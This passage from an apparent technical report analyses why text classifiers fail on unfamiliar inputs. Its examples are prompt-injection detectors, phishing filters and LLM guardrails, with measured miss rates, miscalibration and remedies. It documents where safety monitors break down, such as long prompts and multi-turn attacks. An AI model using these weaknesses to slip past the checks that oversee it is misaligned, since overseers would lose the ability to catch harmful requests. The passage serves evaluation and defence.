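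Horizon-Labs trained its detector on agent-style inputs, and that detector did best on both sets of agent tasks. But the format of the training inputs can't fully explain the results. Sheltron, another small detector trained on such inputs, caught 95.2% of the τ-bench attacks but only 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks. Prismor caught 72.2% of the AgentDojo attacks, although its documentation mentions no agent data.

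### Phishing emails from 2015 to 2025

These tests all compare different kinds of text, but Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026), in *AURA*, tested how well a detector works over time, using phishing emails from each year between 2015 and 2025. Their own detector first checks the links in an email. If there are no links or the result is uncertain, a fine-tuned DistilBERT classifies the text. About two-thirds of the training emails came from collections dated 2005 to 2010, and most of the others were synthetic.

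| Year of phishing emails | F1 (%) | Phishing missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 96.0 | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 97.9 | 0.7 |
| 2019 | 96.9 | 1.9 |
| 2021 | 95.7 | 4.4 |
| 2023 | 93.5 | 5.3 |
| 2025 | 92.5 | 8.7 |

The F1 fell by only about 5 points from its peak in 2017, a modest decline given that most of the detector's real training emails were 15 to 20 years old by the end of the test period. But the change was larger for the people receiving the emails, because the share of phishing that got through rose from 0.7% to 8.7%. With an average of about 270 phishing emails a year, the yearly miss rates have margins of error of up to about 3 points. Small changes between neighboring years may therefore be chance, but the rise since 2017 is too large to be explained by chance.

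Berjawi and colleagues suggest that fraudsters have started using language models and more convincing web addresses. Language models can't explain the whole decline, since F1 was already falling in 2018, years before they were widely available. On a separate collection of spam, F1 showed no steady trend. It was 94.8% in 2015, 91.2% in 2019 and 92.2% in 2025.

The test probably understates the effect of time. All the harmless emails came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, so the test doesn't measure false alarms on recent mail. The part of the detector that checks links was also trained on phishing links collected as late as September 2025.

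### Longer prompts and conversations

Companies that run detectors publish little about how well they work in use. One exception is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team built probes, which read a language model's activations, as Fomin's classifiers do. It used the findings to deploy probes in Google's Gemini models. Probes are not fine-tuned encoders, but any text filter could face the kinds of input changes the team tested.

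The table gives the share of attacks that each of four classifiers missed. The long prompts contain a harmful request among several software projects' worth of code and can reach about a million tokens. In the multi-turn conversations, the harmful intent becomes clear only after several messages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed (%) | Long prompts missed (%) | Multi-turn attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
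| Probe that averages over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 |

The three probes were trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations but not on long prompts. Averaging over tokens fails on long prompts because a 1,000-token request makes up only 0.1% of a million-token prompt. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but the surrounding code can still outweigh the request. The redesigned probe scores short stretches of text and uses the highest score, which solved most of this problem. It still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such conversations.

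Small encoders have a different problem with long inputs. The detectors in Liu's study read between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, so an operator has to split anything longer into pieces. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and these errors are independent, a harmless document of 100 pieces has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of at least one false alarm.

The DeepMind figures come from tests run before deployment. The long prompts and multi-turn conversations were synthetic, but some of the harmless test prompts came from real users. When setting thresholds, the team gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as missed attacks, because attacks are rare.

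### Private training data and disputed labels

Outside testers usually can't check whether a detector was trained on their test data. Liu could examine the training data of only two of the 15 detectors, and the search could find only exact copies, not reworded ones. If Li and Liu had kept their training data private, PIGuard's 95.1% on BIPIA would have looked like strong evidence that it could detect indirect injections in general.

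The test labels can be wrong or debatable too. WildGuardTest, a widely used test set, labels a prompt about translating a historical novel as a jailbreak. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) consider the prompt a harmless academic question. But it also tells the model to override all previous requests, so someone with a stricter definition could reasonably flag it.

Public test prompts may also be easier or harder than the ones a particular service receives. For example, Liu's attacks were fixed in advance, whereas real attackers can adapt to a detector. An operator can measure the false-positive rate directly by labelling a sample of the service's own messages, but confirming a low rate takes a large sample. If a detector flags none of $n$ harmless messages, the operator can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about $3/n$. For a detector that flagged none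 of NotInject's 339 prompts, that limit would be about 0.9% on such prompts. Confirming a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless messages with no false positives.

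## Why the errors go unnoticed

A classifier still returns a class and a confidence score for an unfamiliar text, and the score can be as high as it is for familiar texts. Operators often apply confident predictions automatically and have people review only the uncertain ones, so reviewers may never see the confident mistakes.

### What a softmax head can report

A softmax head divides a total probability of one among the classes that the developer chose. A phishing filter has two, "phishing" and "harmless", and no third class for texts unlike anything in its training data. Suppose the word "verify" gives an email a raw score of 4 for "phishing" and 0 for "harmless", whatever the rest of the email says. The filter's confidence is then

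$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+e^0} = \frac{54.6}{55.6} = 0.982$$

A fake bank notice containing the word gets 98.2%, and so does a real sign-up confirmation.

The result depends only on the difference between the two scores. Raw scores of −6 and −10 also give 98.2%, although two such low scores could be a sign that the email fits neither class. A two-class filter's least confident output is 50% for each class, but a familiar kind of email with evidence for both classes can get that result too.

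Suppose a mail system blocks everything that scores above 90%, delivers everything below 10% and sends the rest to a reviewer. It blocks the sign-up confirmation without a reviewer seeing it. A chart of average confidence looks normal, because real phishing also scores about 98%. The number of blocked emails goes up, as it would in a week with more attacks. If the company later retrains the filter on its reviewers' labels, the new training data won't include this email. The recipient may complain that the confirmation never arrived, which would reveal the mistake. A fake invoice that the filter confidently delivers is harder to discover, because the company learns of it only if the recipient recognizes the fraud and reports it.

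### Calibration on familiar texts

If 98.2% of the training emails that contain "verify" are phishing, a confidence of 98.2% is correct on average for a filter that uses only that word. Training pushes the filter's confidence toward this value because it gives the lowest loss.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $n$ predictions into bins by confidence, for example 90% to 100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

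$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 98% and are right 95% of the time, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 80% and are right 84% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4, or 3.4 percentage points.

If a filter labels texts only by whether they contain "verify", always with 98.2% confidence, and those labels are right 98.2% of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) on the held-out test is zero. If the same rule later gives the right label only 70% of the time, the filter's confidence is still 98.2%, and its ECE is 28.2 points. A low ECE on held-out texts therefore can't rule out reliance on a cue.

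In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) looked for this combination in five fine-tuned models, including BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Much as Du and colleagues had done, they counted a prediction as based on a shortcut if its most influential words were among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label. On AG News, the collection of short news items, 92% to 97% of predictions met this definition, and every model had an ECE of about 1 point. One model classified a world news item about the United States seeking better ties with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business.

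The definition also counts words that any reader would use, such as "President" in world news, so the share of harmful shortcuts must be lower. Bihani and Rayz also make the broader claim that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results give it little support. On a set of questions sorted by type, BERT had the highest share of shortcut predictions of the five models (97%) and by far the worst calibration (an ECE of 39 points).

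The figures for film reviews look wrong. The models had F1 scores of 90% to 95% on SST-2 but ECEs of 44 to 47 points. Confidence in a two-class task can't be below 50%, so the models would have had to be barely above 50% confident about nearly every review. The calculation may have used the probability of "positive" even when the model predicted "negative". A correct negative prediction would then count as one with almost no confidence. The result for AG News, which has four classes, doesn't show this problem.

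ECE can itself be substantially biased, and it depends on how researchers choose the bins, according to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges. The study also warns that an uninformative model can appear well calibrated. For example, if 5% of emails are phishing, a filter that gives every email a 95% chance of being harmless has an ECE of zero but would catch no phishing emails.

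Fine-tuned encoders vary a lot in calibration even without a shift. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the large version of DeBERTa was 98.0% accurate on CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.3 points. On the hardest dataset, it was 71.0% accurate with an ECE of 14.1 points. Keeping only its most confident 80% of answers on that dataset raised accuracy to just 77.4%, so many of the errors were among the more confident answers.

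### Confidence on unfamiliar formats

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured how calibration changes when a guardrail, a model that checks a language model's inputs or outputs, is given text in a new format. It tested the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters and was built to classify prompts and responses.

| Test | Format | F1 (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
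| Eight standard tests | Prompts or responses | 66 to 86 | 2 to 9 |
| ATBench | Records of an AI agent's actions | 9.8 | 49.2 |
| PolicyGuardBench | Behavior to judge against a stated policy | 4.3 | 41.4 |
| DynaBench | Behavior to judge against a stated policy | 56.7 | 39.5 |

Pham and colleagues tested six open guardrails, with up to 8 billion parameters, without their own training method. All six had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30 points on at least one of the three unfamiliar tests. F1 scores on the first two tests were so low that calibration errors of this size almost certainly mean overconfidence. An operator who reviewed only low-confidence decisions would therefore miss most of the mistakes.

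The two policy tests also change what "unsafe" means. An action can break a company's rule without being harmful by the standards Qwen3Guard learned, so some of the apparent overconfidence on those tests comes from the difference in definitions. ATBench has less of this problem because it mainly changes the format.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant $T$ chosen on labelled data. With $T = 2$, scores of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the confidence falls from 98.2% to 88.1%. The real phishing email and the sign-up confirmation get the same reduction, so scaling doesn't help separate them. With two classes, it leaves the ranking of texts by confidence unchanged.

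Pham and colleagues tried temperature scaling on a version of Qwen3Guard that they had trained further on several formats. The scaling reduced the ECE from 26.4 to 22.4 points on ATBench, from 38.1 to 20.7 on PolicyGuardBench and from 25.4 to 12.3 on DynaBench. They had chosen the temperature $T$ on their own synthetic examples, and although these included agent records, $T$ was still too small for the outside tests.

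### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Confidence scores can be inaccurate without causing wrong decisions. A phishing filter works if phishing emails score higher than harmless ones and the threshold lies between them, so it can fail in two ways. If many harmless emails score higher than phishing emails, no threshold will separate the two groups. The scores can also move past the threshold while phishing still scores higher than harmless mail. For example, if harmless emails that used to score below 0.5 now score up to 0.7, a filter with a threshold of 0.6 will raise false alarms, even if all phishing still scores above 0.9.

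Hakim and colleagues found mostly the second kind of failure in their 2026 phishing study. They considered an organization, such as a hospital, that has to choose a threshold using public emails because privacy rules prevent it from collecting and labelling its own legitimate mail. The researchers trained classifiers on older phishing and legitimate emails and set each threshold so that about 1% of the legitimate emails in a validation set exceeded it. They then tested the classifiers on DataPhish 2025, after removing near-copies of training emails.

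One classifier used word frequencies, and another used embeddings, the vectors that a pretrained model produces for each email. The table shows averages over five splits of the data for three sources of older legitimate mail.

| Source of legitimate mail | Word frequencies: false positives (%) | Word frequencies: phishing caught (%) | Embeddings: false positives (%) | Embeddings: phishing caught (%) |
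|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin, 2002 | 22.9 | 98.2 | 20.2 | 99.7 |
| CEAS, 2008 | 8.8 | 93.7 | 10.6 | 98.9 |
| Ling-Spam, an academic mailing list | 71.7 | 99.6 | 93.6 | 100.0 |

With SpamAssassin, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get more than 2,000 false alarms instead of the 100 it had planned for. The usual held-out test did not reveal this problem, because the two classifiers had false-positive rates of only 0.9% and 1.2% when the test emails came from the same older collections as the training emails.

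A more cautious threshold helped only partly. When the researchers set thresholds above the scores of all legitimate validation emails, the embedding classifier still flagged 8.9% of the new legitimate mail. The SpamAssassin validation set contained about 409 legitimate emails, so a threshold set to flag 1% of them depends on only the four or so with the highest scores. Those few emails are weak evidence of how high legitimate emails will score in another collection.

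The change in legitimate mail caused most of the problem. When the researchers kept the source of legitimate mail the same and tested on phishing rewritten by language models, no classifier's false-positive rate exceeded 1.2%. When they instead kept the phishing source the same and switched between older collections of legitimate mail, the better of the two classifiers had a false-positive rate of 7.6% to 58.4% in four of the six combinations.

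After training with SpamAssassin, the classifiers ranked the new mail well overall, with AUCs of 0.977 for word frequencies and 0.984 for embeddings. Hakim and colleagues therefore blame the thresholds rather than the ranking. They are mostly right, but the ranking was weaker at the low false-positive rates the hospital needs. With thresholds set on the new mail to give exactly 1% false positives, the two classifiers caught 67.8% and 65.7% of the phishing. Classifiers trained on DataPhish itself caught 85.7% and 93.6%, at false-positive rates of 0.8% and 1.6%. Perfectly chosen thresholds would therefore have fixed the false alarms but still let through about a third of the phishing.

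None of these classifiers was a fine-tuned transformer. The embedding classifier comes closest, but it used linear probing on a frozen model. Fine-tuned encoders can have the same problem. On Qualifire, Akinrele and Gowda's encoders ranked prompts better than word counts did but had lower F1 scores. The change in a fine-tuned encoder's false-positive rate on this mail has not been measured.

### Machine-written phishing

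Hakim and colleagues cite another phishing study with the same pattern. In *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails* (Gutierrez, Villegas-Ch and Govea, 2026), detectors kept an AUC above 0.96 but lost 28 points of F1. However, every email in that study is phishing, and the detectors distinguish emails written by people from emails written by language models. The result is therefore not direct evidence of how well detectors distinguish phishing from legitimate mail.

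Gutierrez and colleagues trained three detectors, each on human-written emails and emails from one language model (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.2 or Llama 3.3). The detectors used decision trees to combine 17 measures of style, such as sentence length and the frequency of polite words. At the standard threshold of 0.5, the average F1 was 99.9% on emails from the same language model as in training and 71.9% on emails from a different one.

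The scores behind this average varied widely between pairs. Detectors transferred almost perfectly between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, with F1 scores above 98%, while the four combinations involving Llama scored between 47.2% and 69.4%. The lowest score came from a detector trained on DeepSeek and tested on Llama. If false alarms stayed as rare as before, that detector caught only about 31% of Llama's emails. The missed emails scored below the threshold, whereas in the hospital example harmless ones scored above it.

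Gutierrez and colleagues then chose a new threshold using labels for 30% of the new language model's emails (about 500) and some human-written ones. The average F1 on unfamiliar models rose to 95.7%, and the lowest to 92.1%. The remaining gap of 4 points suggests that the ranking had also become slightly worse. Choosing the new threshold required labels from the new source, which an operator who hasn't noticed the problem is unlikely to have collected.

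### Alarms for unfamiliar text

An operator could instead try to detect unfamiliar texts and send them to a person. The simplest alarm goes off when the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, is below a cutoff. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this alarm on classifiers trained on film-review phrases from SST-2. They mixed in texts from five other datasets, including online discussions and sentences from translation collections, and set the cutoff so that the alarm caught 95% of these unfamiliar texts. They then counted how many ordinary review phrases also set it off.

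A random alarm that caught 95% of unfamiliar texts would also wrongly flag 95% of the film review phrases. Alarms based on older models' confidence did about as badly. When the unfamiliar texts were online discussions, they flagged nearly all the reviews, because the models were often more confident about unfamiliar texts than about reviews. BERT and the other pretrained transformers always did better than chance, but a RoBERTa classifier's confidence scores for reviews still overlapped considerably with its scores for sentences from a translation dataset.

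*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2021) explains why familiar words are a particular problem for this alarm. Suppose a classifier sorts texts by topic, and most of its training texts about the company Apple contain the company's name. The sentence "I ate an apple this morning" belongs to none of the topics, but a classifier that relies on the word will assign it to the company with high confidence, so the alarm won't go off. An article about Tim Cook and tablet computers that never mentions Apple by name may get a low confidence and set off the alarm, even though it belongs to the topic.

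To test unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones, Moon and colleagues trained BERT on a quarter of the categories in a set of Amazon product reviews and treated the other categories as unfamiliar. Reviews of different products often share words. Reviews of car products, for example, contained many of the keywords for irons. When a familiar review was paired with an unfamiliar one, BERT was more confident about the familiar review in 78.5% of pairs. The confidence cutoff that made the two error rates equal missed 28% of the unfamiliar reviews and wrongly flagged 28% of the familiar ones. Telling Amazon reviews from IMDB film reviews was easier, and BERT was more confident about the familiar review in 93.3% of those pairs.

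They also replaced the softmax head with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so that a text could get a low score for all of them. This raised the share of correctly ordered pairs only from 78.5% to 80.6%. A head like this can reject a text with low raw scores for every class, but a familiar keyword still produces a high score for one of them. (The paper's main proposal is a training method that discourages reliance on keywords.)

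A second kind of alarm stores the classifier's pooled embeddings of the training texts and flags any new text whose embedding is unusually far from all of them. This can catch a text that is unlike anything in the training data but still gets a confident prediction, such as an email in another language.

However, fine-tuning shapes these vectors to predict the label. If the classifier ignores the context of "verify", a sign-up confirmation and a phishing email can have nearly the same vector, and the distance between them is too small to set off the alarm. When Moon and colleagues plotted BERT's vectors for the Amazon reviews, familiar and unfamiliar products were mixed together. The plot compresses hundreds of dimensions into two, so some distance measure might still separate the two groups. Vectors from the original pretrained model might keep more of the context, but they would also respond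 to changes that don't affect the label, such as a new email signature.

A third approach compares batches of text, such as this month's emails and the validation set. The operator can compare the distributions of scores, lengths or word frequencies, or train another classifier to tell the two batches apart. This can reveal changes too small to see in any single text, but what it detects depends on the size of the batches. Suppose a filter normally flags 5% of emails. A rise to 6.5% could easily be chance if each batch has 1,000 emails. If each has a million, even a rise to 5.1% is statistically significant, though it may be too small to matter.

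Batch tests also can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In the phishing study, classifiers trained with SpamAssassin mail flagged about a fifth of the legitimate mail in DataPhish. When Hakim and colleagues instead trained on DataPhish and tested on the older collections, no classifier's average false-positive rate exceeded 1%. The two collections are equally easy to tell apart in either direction, so an alarm for changed text would go off both times, even though the threshold failed only in the first case.

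### Estimating accuracy without labels

The accuracy of a classifier $f$ on new texts is the average probability that its answer is the correct label:

$$A_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{new}}(x)}\big[\,p_{\text{new}}(y = f(x) \mid x)\,\big]$$

Unlabelled texts show which inputs $x$ occur, but not $p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$, the labels that go with them. Two sets of emails can contain the same words and get the same predictions but have different correct labels, so no calculation from the words and predictions alone could give the right accuracy for both.

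*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that even someone who knew the complete training distribution and the complete distribution of new texts could not estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy without an assumption about the shift strong enough to determine the new texts' labels, so no estimation method works for every kind of shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the same point about estimating how common each class is.

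More unlabelled data doesn't help. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example with two features, in which the old and new data differ only in their labels. The classifier should use one feature and ignore the other, but no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data can show which one to use.

The phishing filter from the start of the report shows how much the assumption can matter. Of the 10,000 emails it checked, 500 were phishing. It flagged 545 and was right about 450 of those. Suppose it flags 1,000 out of 10,000 a month later. The table lists three possible explanations.

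| What changed | Phishing among the 1,000 flagged | False alarms | Phishing missed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share of phishing | 910 | 90 | 101 | 98.1 |
| More emails of the kinds it already flagged | 826 | 174 | 48 | 97.8 |
| A new kind of harmless email that it flags | 450 | 550 | 50 | 94.0 |

The first row applies if the filter's recall and false-positive rate haven't changed, the second if a flagged email is as likely to be phishing as before, and the third if none of the additional alarms is real. Someone could find the right explanation by reading a sample of the flagged emails, but that means labelling them.

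The standard correction for covariate shift is to reweight the old labelled texts. This works under the second explanation but not under the third, where the new emails have no counterpart among the old ones. If reweighting fails, the operator still can't conclude that the labelling rules have changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* warns against this inference because one poor weighting procedure can fail for other reasons.

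The simplest way to estimate accuracy on new texts is to average the classifier's confidence, which gives the correct figure if the classifier is well calibrated on those texts. For the filter whose confidence is always 98.2%, the estimate would stay at 98.2% even if its accuracy fell.

Hakim and colleagues tested a label-free way of correcting thresholds that instead assumes the scores of new emails form two groups. They fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores, treated the lower group as legitimate mail and set the threshold so that 1% of that group would exceed it. On the older collections, the best of the trained classifiers then had false-positive rates between 0.2% and 3.4%. On DataPhish, the best rates were 5.0% after training with SpamAssassin and 8.3% after training with CEAS. After training with Ling-Spam, the rate was 0.8%, but the classifier caught only 66% of the phishing.

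Each method still had a false-positive rate between 5.5% and 8.5% when given the true share of phishing in the new mail, which no operator would know. Knowing the share doesn't reveal which emails are phishing when some legitimate emails have equally high scores.

### Predicting a guardrail's errors

A more ambitious approach is to train a second model to recognize the first one's mistakes. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tried this for guardrails at Microsoft. They intended it for services whose privacy rules forbid people to read customers' prompts but allow another model to process them. The second model receives a text and the guardrail's decision and predicts whether the decision is correct. They trained it on labelled public datasets, with no labels from the service itself.

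The researchers ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary prompts, using three guardrails with 2 to 20 billion parameters. In the table, GPT-5.4 uses instructions and ten labelled examples, and its figures are for the version whose examples were selected automatically. Phi-4 is a 14-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA.

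| Guardrail | Guardrail's own accuracy (%) | Errors predicted by GPT-5.4: accuracy (%) | Errors predicted by Phi-4: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 58 | 82.5 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 68 | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20B | 69 | 82.7 | 76.2 |

A second model that labeled every guardrail decision correct would be right as often as the guardrail itself, so the guardrail's accuracy is the natural baseline. Both models beat it on average, but GPT-5.4 beat it on only 6 of the 13 datasets with Qwen3Guard and found only 61% of that guardrail's errors.

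With two classes, identifying a wrong decision also identifies the right answer. The second model is therefore another classifier for the same task, and much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better at that task than the guardrails. A second model can also fail on the same unfamiliar texts as the first. Faulkner and colleagues report some failures that their second models shared.

The fine-tuned models also gave a probability that each decision was correct. Phi-4 gave a higher probability to a correct decision than to a wrong one in 73% to 78% of pairs, depending on the guardrail. But its expected calibration error was between 21 and 23 points, so its average probability would be a poor estimate of the guardrail's accuracy. The researchers recommend using the probabilities to rank decisions, not to estimate accuracy.

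A ranking lets a service accept the most reliable decisions and send the rest to a stronger model. The best second model for each guardrail would let the service accept 24% to 36% of all decisions with no more than 10% of the accepted ones wrong. Of all decisions, 33% to 44% were wrong. These error rates come from test collections with many attacks, so they would not carry over to a service where attacks are rare.

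The researchers had labels for the left-out datasets, so they could find the cutoff at which 10% of accepted decisions were wrong. A service that can't read its prompts has no such labels, and a cutoff chosen on public data may produce a different error rate on the service's traffic.

Errors are even harder to predict when privacy rules prevent even models from processing readable text. For services under such rules, Faulkner and colleagues replaced each text with a noisy string of 3,072 ones and zeros derived from its embedding. Predicting errors from these strings was 3 points more accurate than the baseline for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 1 point more accurate for Granite Guardian and slightly less accurate for Qwen3Guard. If at most 10% of accepted decisions could be wrong, the service could accept 14% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of the other two guardrails' decisions.

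## Trials of remedies

Most attempts to fix these failures change the training data, the training procedure or the system around the classifier. Many remedies improve accuracy on unfamiliar inputs but reduce it on the original test, so each has to be judged on both.

### Adding examples that contradict the cue

The most direct remedy is to show a classifier more examples in which the cue is wrong. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tried this in their 2019 HANS study. They trained BERT on MNLI plus new pairs with the same sentence structures as HANS, and it then did very well on HANS. To check whether it had only memorized the templates, they repeated the experiment without some of the sentence types. BERT handled some of the missing types, such as sentences that begin with an adverb like "probably". But when the training data lacked passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis ("The doctor was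 helped by the actor" entails "The actor helped the doctor"), it got none of them right. The data still contained passive sentences with the opposite label, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailment".

Developers can also remove examples that support the cue. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, sorted MNLI's training pairs into 100 bins by the percentage of words the two sentences shared, then discarded pairs until each bin had equal numbers of the three labels. This left 235,000 of the 392,000 pairs, in which word overlap no longer predicted the label. The table shows BERT's accuracy, averaged over five runs.

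| Training data | MNLI (%) | HANS, overlap gives the right answer (%) | HANS, overlap misleads (%) | HANS, all pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 84.7 | 97.7 | 32.4 | 65.0 |
| Balanced pairs | 81.6 | 79.1 | 48.8 | 63.9 |

Balancing improved accuracy on pairs where overlap misleads but reduced it on the rest. The BERT trained on all pairs answered "entailment" for 97.7% of the HANS pairs with that label and 67.6% of the others, a difference of 30 points. The BERT trained on balanced data did so for 79.1% and 51.2%, a difference of 28 points. It answered "entailment" less often but was no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that overlap isn't the main cause of the failure on HANS. Another possibility is that BERT needs positive evidence about word order, which discarding pairs can't supply. Losing 40% of the training data probably accounts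 for part of the 3-point drop on MNLI.

Counterfactual training pairs each text with an edited version that has the opposite label, as in a contrast set. Any word the edit leaves unchanged, such as "pizza" in a restaurant review, appears equally often with both labels and stops being a cue. But the words that editors change become more predictive. If they usually turn praise into criticism by inserting "not", a classifier can learn to rely on "not" and miss other kinds of criticism. Editors have to vary their changes for the same reason that the HANS-like examples had to include passive sentences with both labels.

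### Training on several email collections

Training on more varied sources should also make any one source's cues less reliable. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters to label emails as spam or legitimate. They trained "specialist" versions only on Enron emails and "generalist" versions on Enron, SpamAssassin and a newer phishing collection. They trained a third set on the same three collections, but taught these versions to list warning signs, such as urgency or a request for a password, before answering.

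| Model | Specialist, tested on Enron: accuracy (%) | Generalist, tested on all three: accuracy (%) | Generalist that lists warning signs: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0 | 68.2 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.1 | 91.3 | 74.7 |
| Mistral 12B | 81.4 | 83.8 | 74.4 |

Bobe and colleagues conclude that Gemma benefits from varied data and that Llama can't combine different styles of email. The first two columns don't establish either claim, because they come from different test sets. A useful comparison would test a specialist and a generalist on a collection that neither had trained on, but every generalist had trained on all three. Gemma's 64.1% is also low for held-out emails from a familiar source, so its specialist training may have gone wrong.

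Listing warning signs lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 points. Bobe and colleagues suggest that the rigid format may have constrained Gemma, and that written reasoning may need a larger model or more trainable weights.

The Gemma generalist was also used to look for wrong labels, and its confident predictions contradicted 18% of the labels in the three collections. Some of those labels were clearly wrong, including one that marked an advance-fee fraud letter as legitimate. But Gemma's accuracy of 91.3% means that its predictions contradicted only about 9% of the test labels, which is hard to reconcile with 18%. Many of the disputed labels may be correct.

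### Three ways to change training

Group reweighting changes how much each example counts. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, so a group's influence depends on its share $w_g$. Reweighting gives all $G$ groups the same influence:

$$\sum_g w_g L_g \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{G}\sum_g L_g$$

In the phishing example, where "verify" agrees with the label in 95% of emails, reweighting would make each email where it disagrees count 19 times as much as one where it agrees. A rule based only on "verify" would then be right on half of the weighted examples, no better than guessing. The developer has to know which emails belong to each group, or guess from the mistakes of a first classifier.

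A product of experts trains the classifier alongside a simple second model that sees only the cues. During training, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales them to add up to one:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{cue}}(y \mid x)$$

If the cue model already assigns 95% probability to the label that "verify" indicates, the emails that agree with the cue and those that contradict it push the main classifier's weight for "verify" equally in opposite directions from the start. Learning the cue therefore gives the main classifier no benefit. The developer discards the cue model after training.

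In last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, the developer freezes the encoder of a fine-tuned classifier and trains a new head on equal numbers of examples from each group. This takes little compute, but it can only change how the head uses the encoder's existing features.

MASKER, a method Moon and colleagues proposed in 2021, targets keywords instead of groups. It hides the keywords in some training texts and trains the model to predict them from the context. In others it hides the context and penalizes the model for a confident answer based on the keywords alone, so the classifier should have low confidence about the topic of a text reduced to "Apple". Moon and colleagues report that this improved the detection of unfamiliar texts and accuracy across domains without lowering accuracy on texts like the training data. The method suits tasks where keywords are weak evidence.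 A review reduced to "terrible" probably is negative, so training a classifier to have low confidence about it discards real evidence.

### Results on HANS and CivilComments

Ravuru and Srivastava tried several such methods on BERT and RoBERTa, using the cues their automated search found. For each cue, they grouped examples by label and by whether the cue was present. The table shows averages over three runs.

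| Training | BERT: HANS (%) | BERT: CivilComments, worst group (%) | RoBERTa: HANS (%) | RoBERTa: CivilComments, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4 | 59.0 | 74.5 | 55.7 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 66.0 | 78.0 | 64.9 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0 | 64.7 | 78.6 | 61.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | no gain | 71.8 | no gain | 72.1 |

The product of experts with group weights did best on HANS, and last-layer retraining did best on CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute last-layer retraining's failure on HANS to the frozen encoder, since a new head can't reweight grammatical patterns that are spread across three classes. With BERT, last-layer retraining also lowered the MNLI score by 3.4 points.

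With the remedy, BERT gained 12.6 points on HANS and lost at most 1.2 points on MNLI. But its HANS score of 65% is still poor, since always answering "entailment" would score 50%, and the three runs varied by more than 4 points. Delbari and Pilehvar's BERT also averaged 65.0% without any remedy, after five passes of ordinary training on all of MNLI. Bhargava and colleagues got an even larger gain by switching training programs. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa under ordinary training raised the score by 22 points.

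There is little sign that the improvement extends beyond HANS. On SNLI, BERT scored 80.1% with ordinary training and 80.0% with the method that did best on HANS. On ANLI, a set of pairs that people wrote to fool classifiers, the plain product of experts scored 23% to 30%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer without using hand-labeled identity groups. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% that earlier researchers obtained with such labels. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, so a forum would get about 160 more wrong decisions per 10,000 comments, but fewer mistakes about the groups the classifier had handled worst.

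The choice of cues affected the result. The ten single words most strongly associated with a label were all insults, and last-layer retraining with them as cues reached only 64.8%. With a product of experts, however, the insults worked better than UNMASK's cues (69.3% versus 66.0%). With UNMASK's cues, which include identity terms, BERT was more accurate on harmless comments that mention each of the eight identities and less accurate on toxic ones. Making a classifier less likely to flag comments about Muslims, for example, prevents some false alarms but also lets through some abuse of Muslims.

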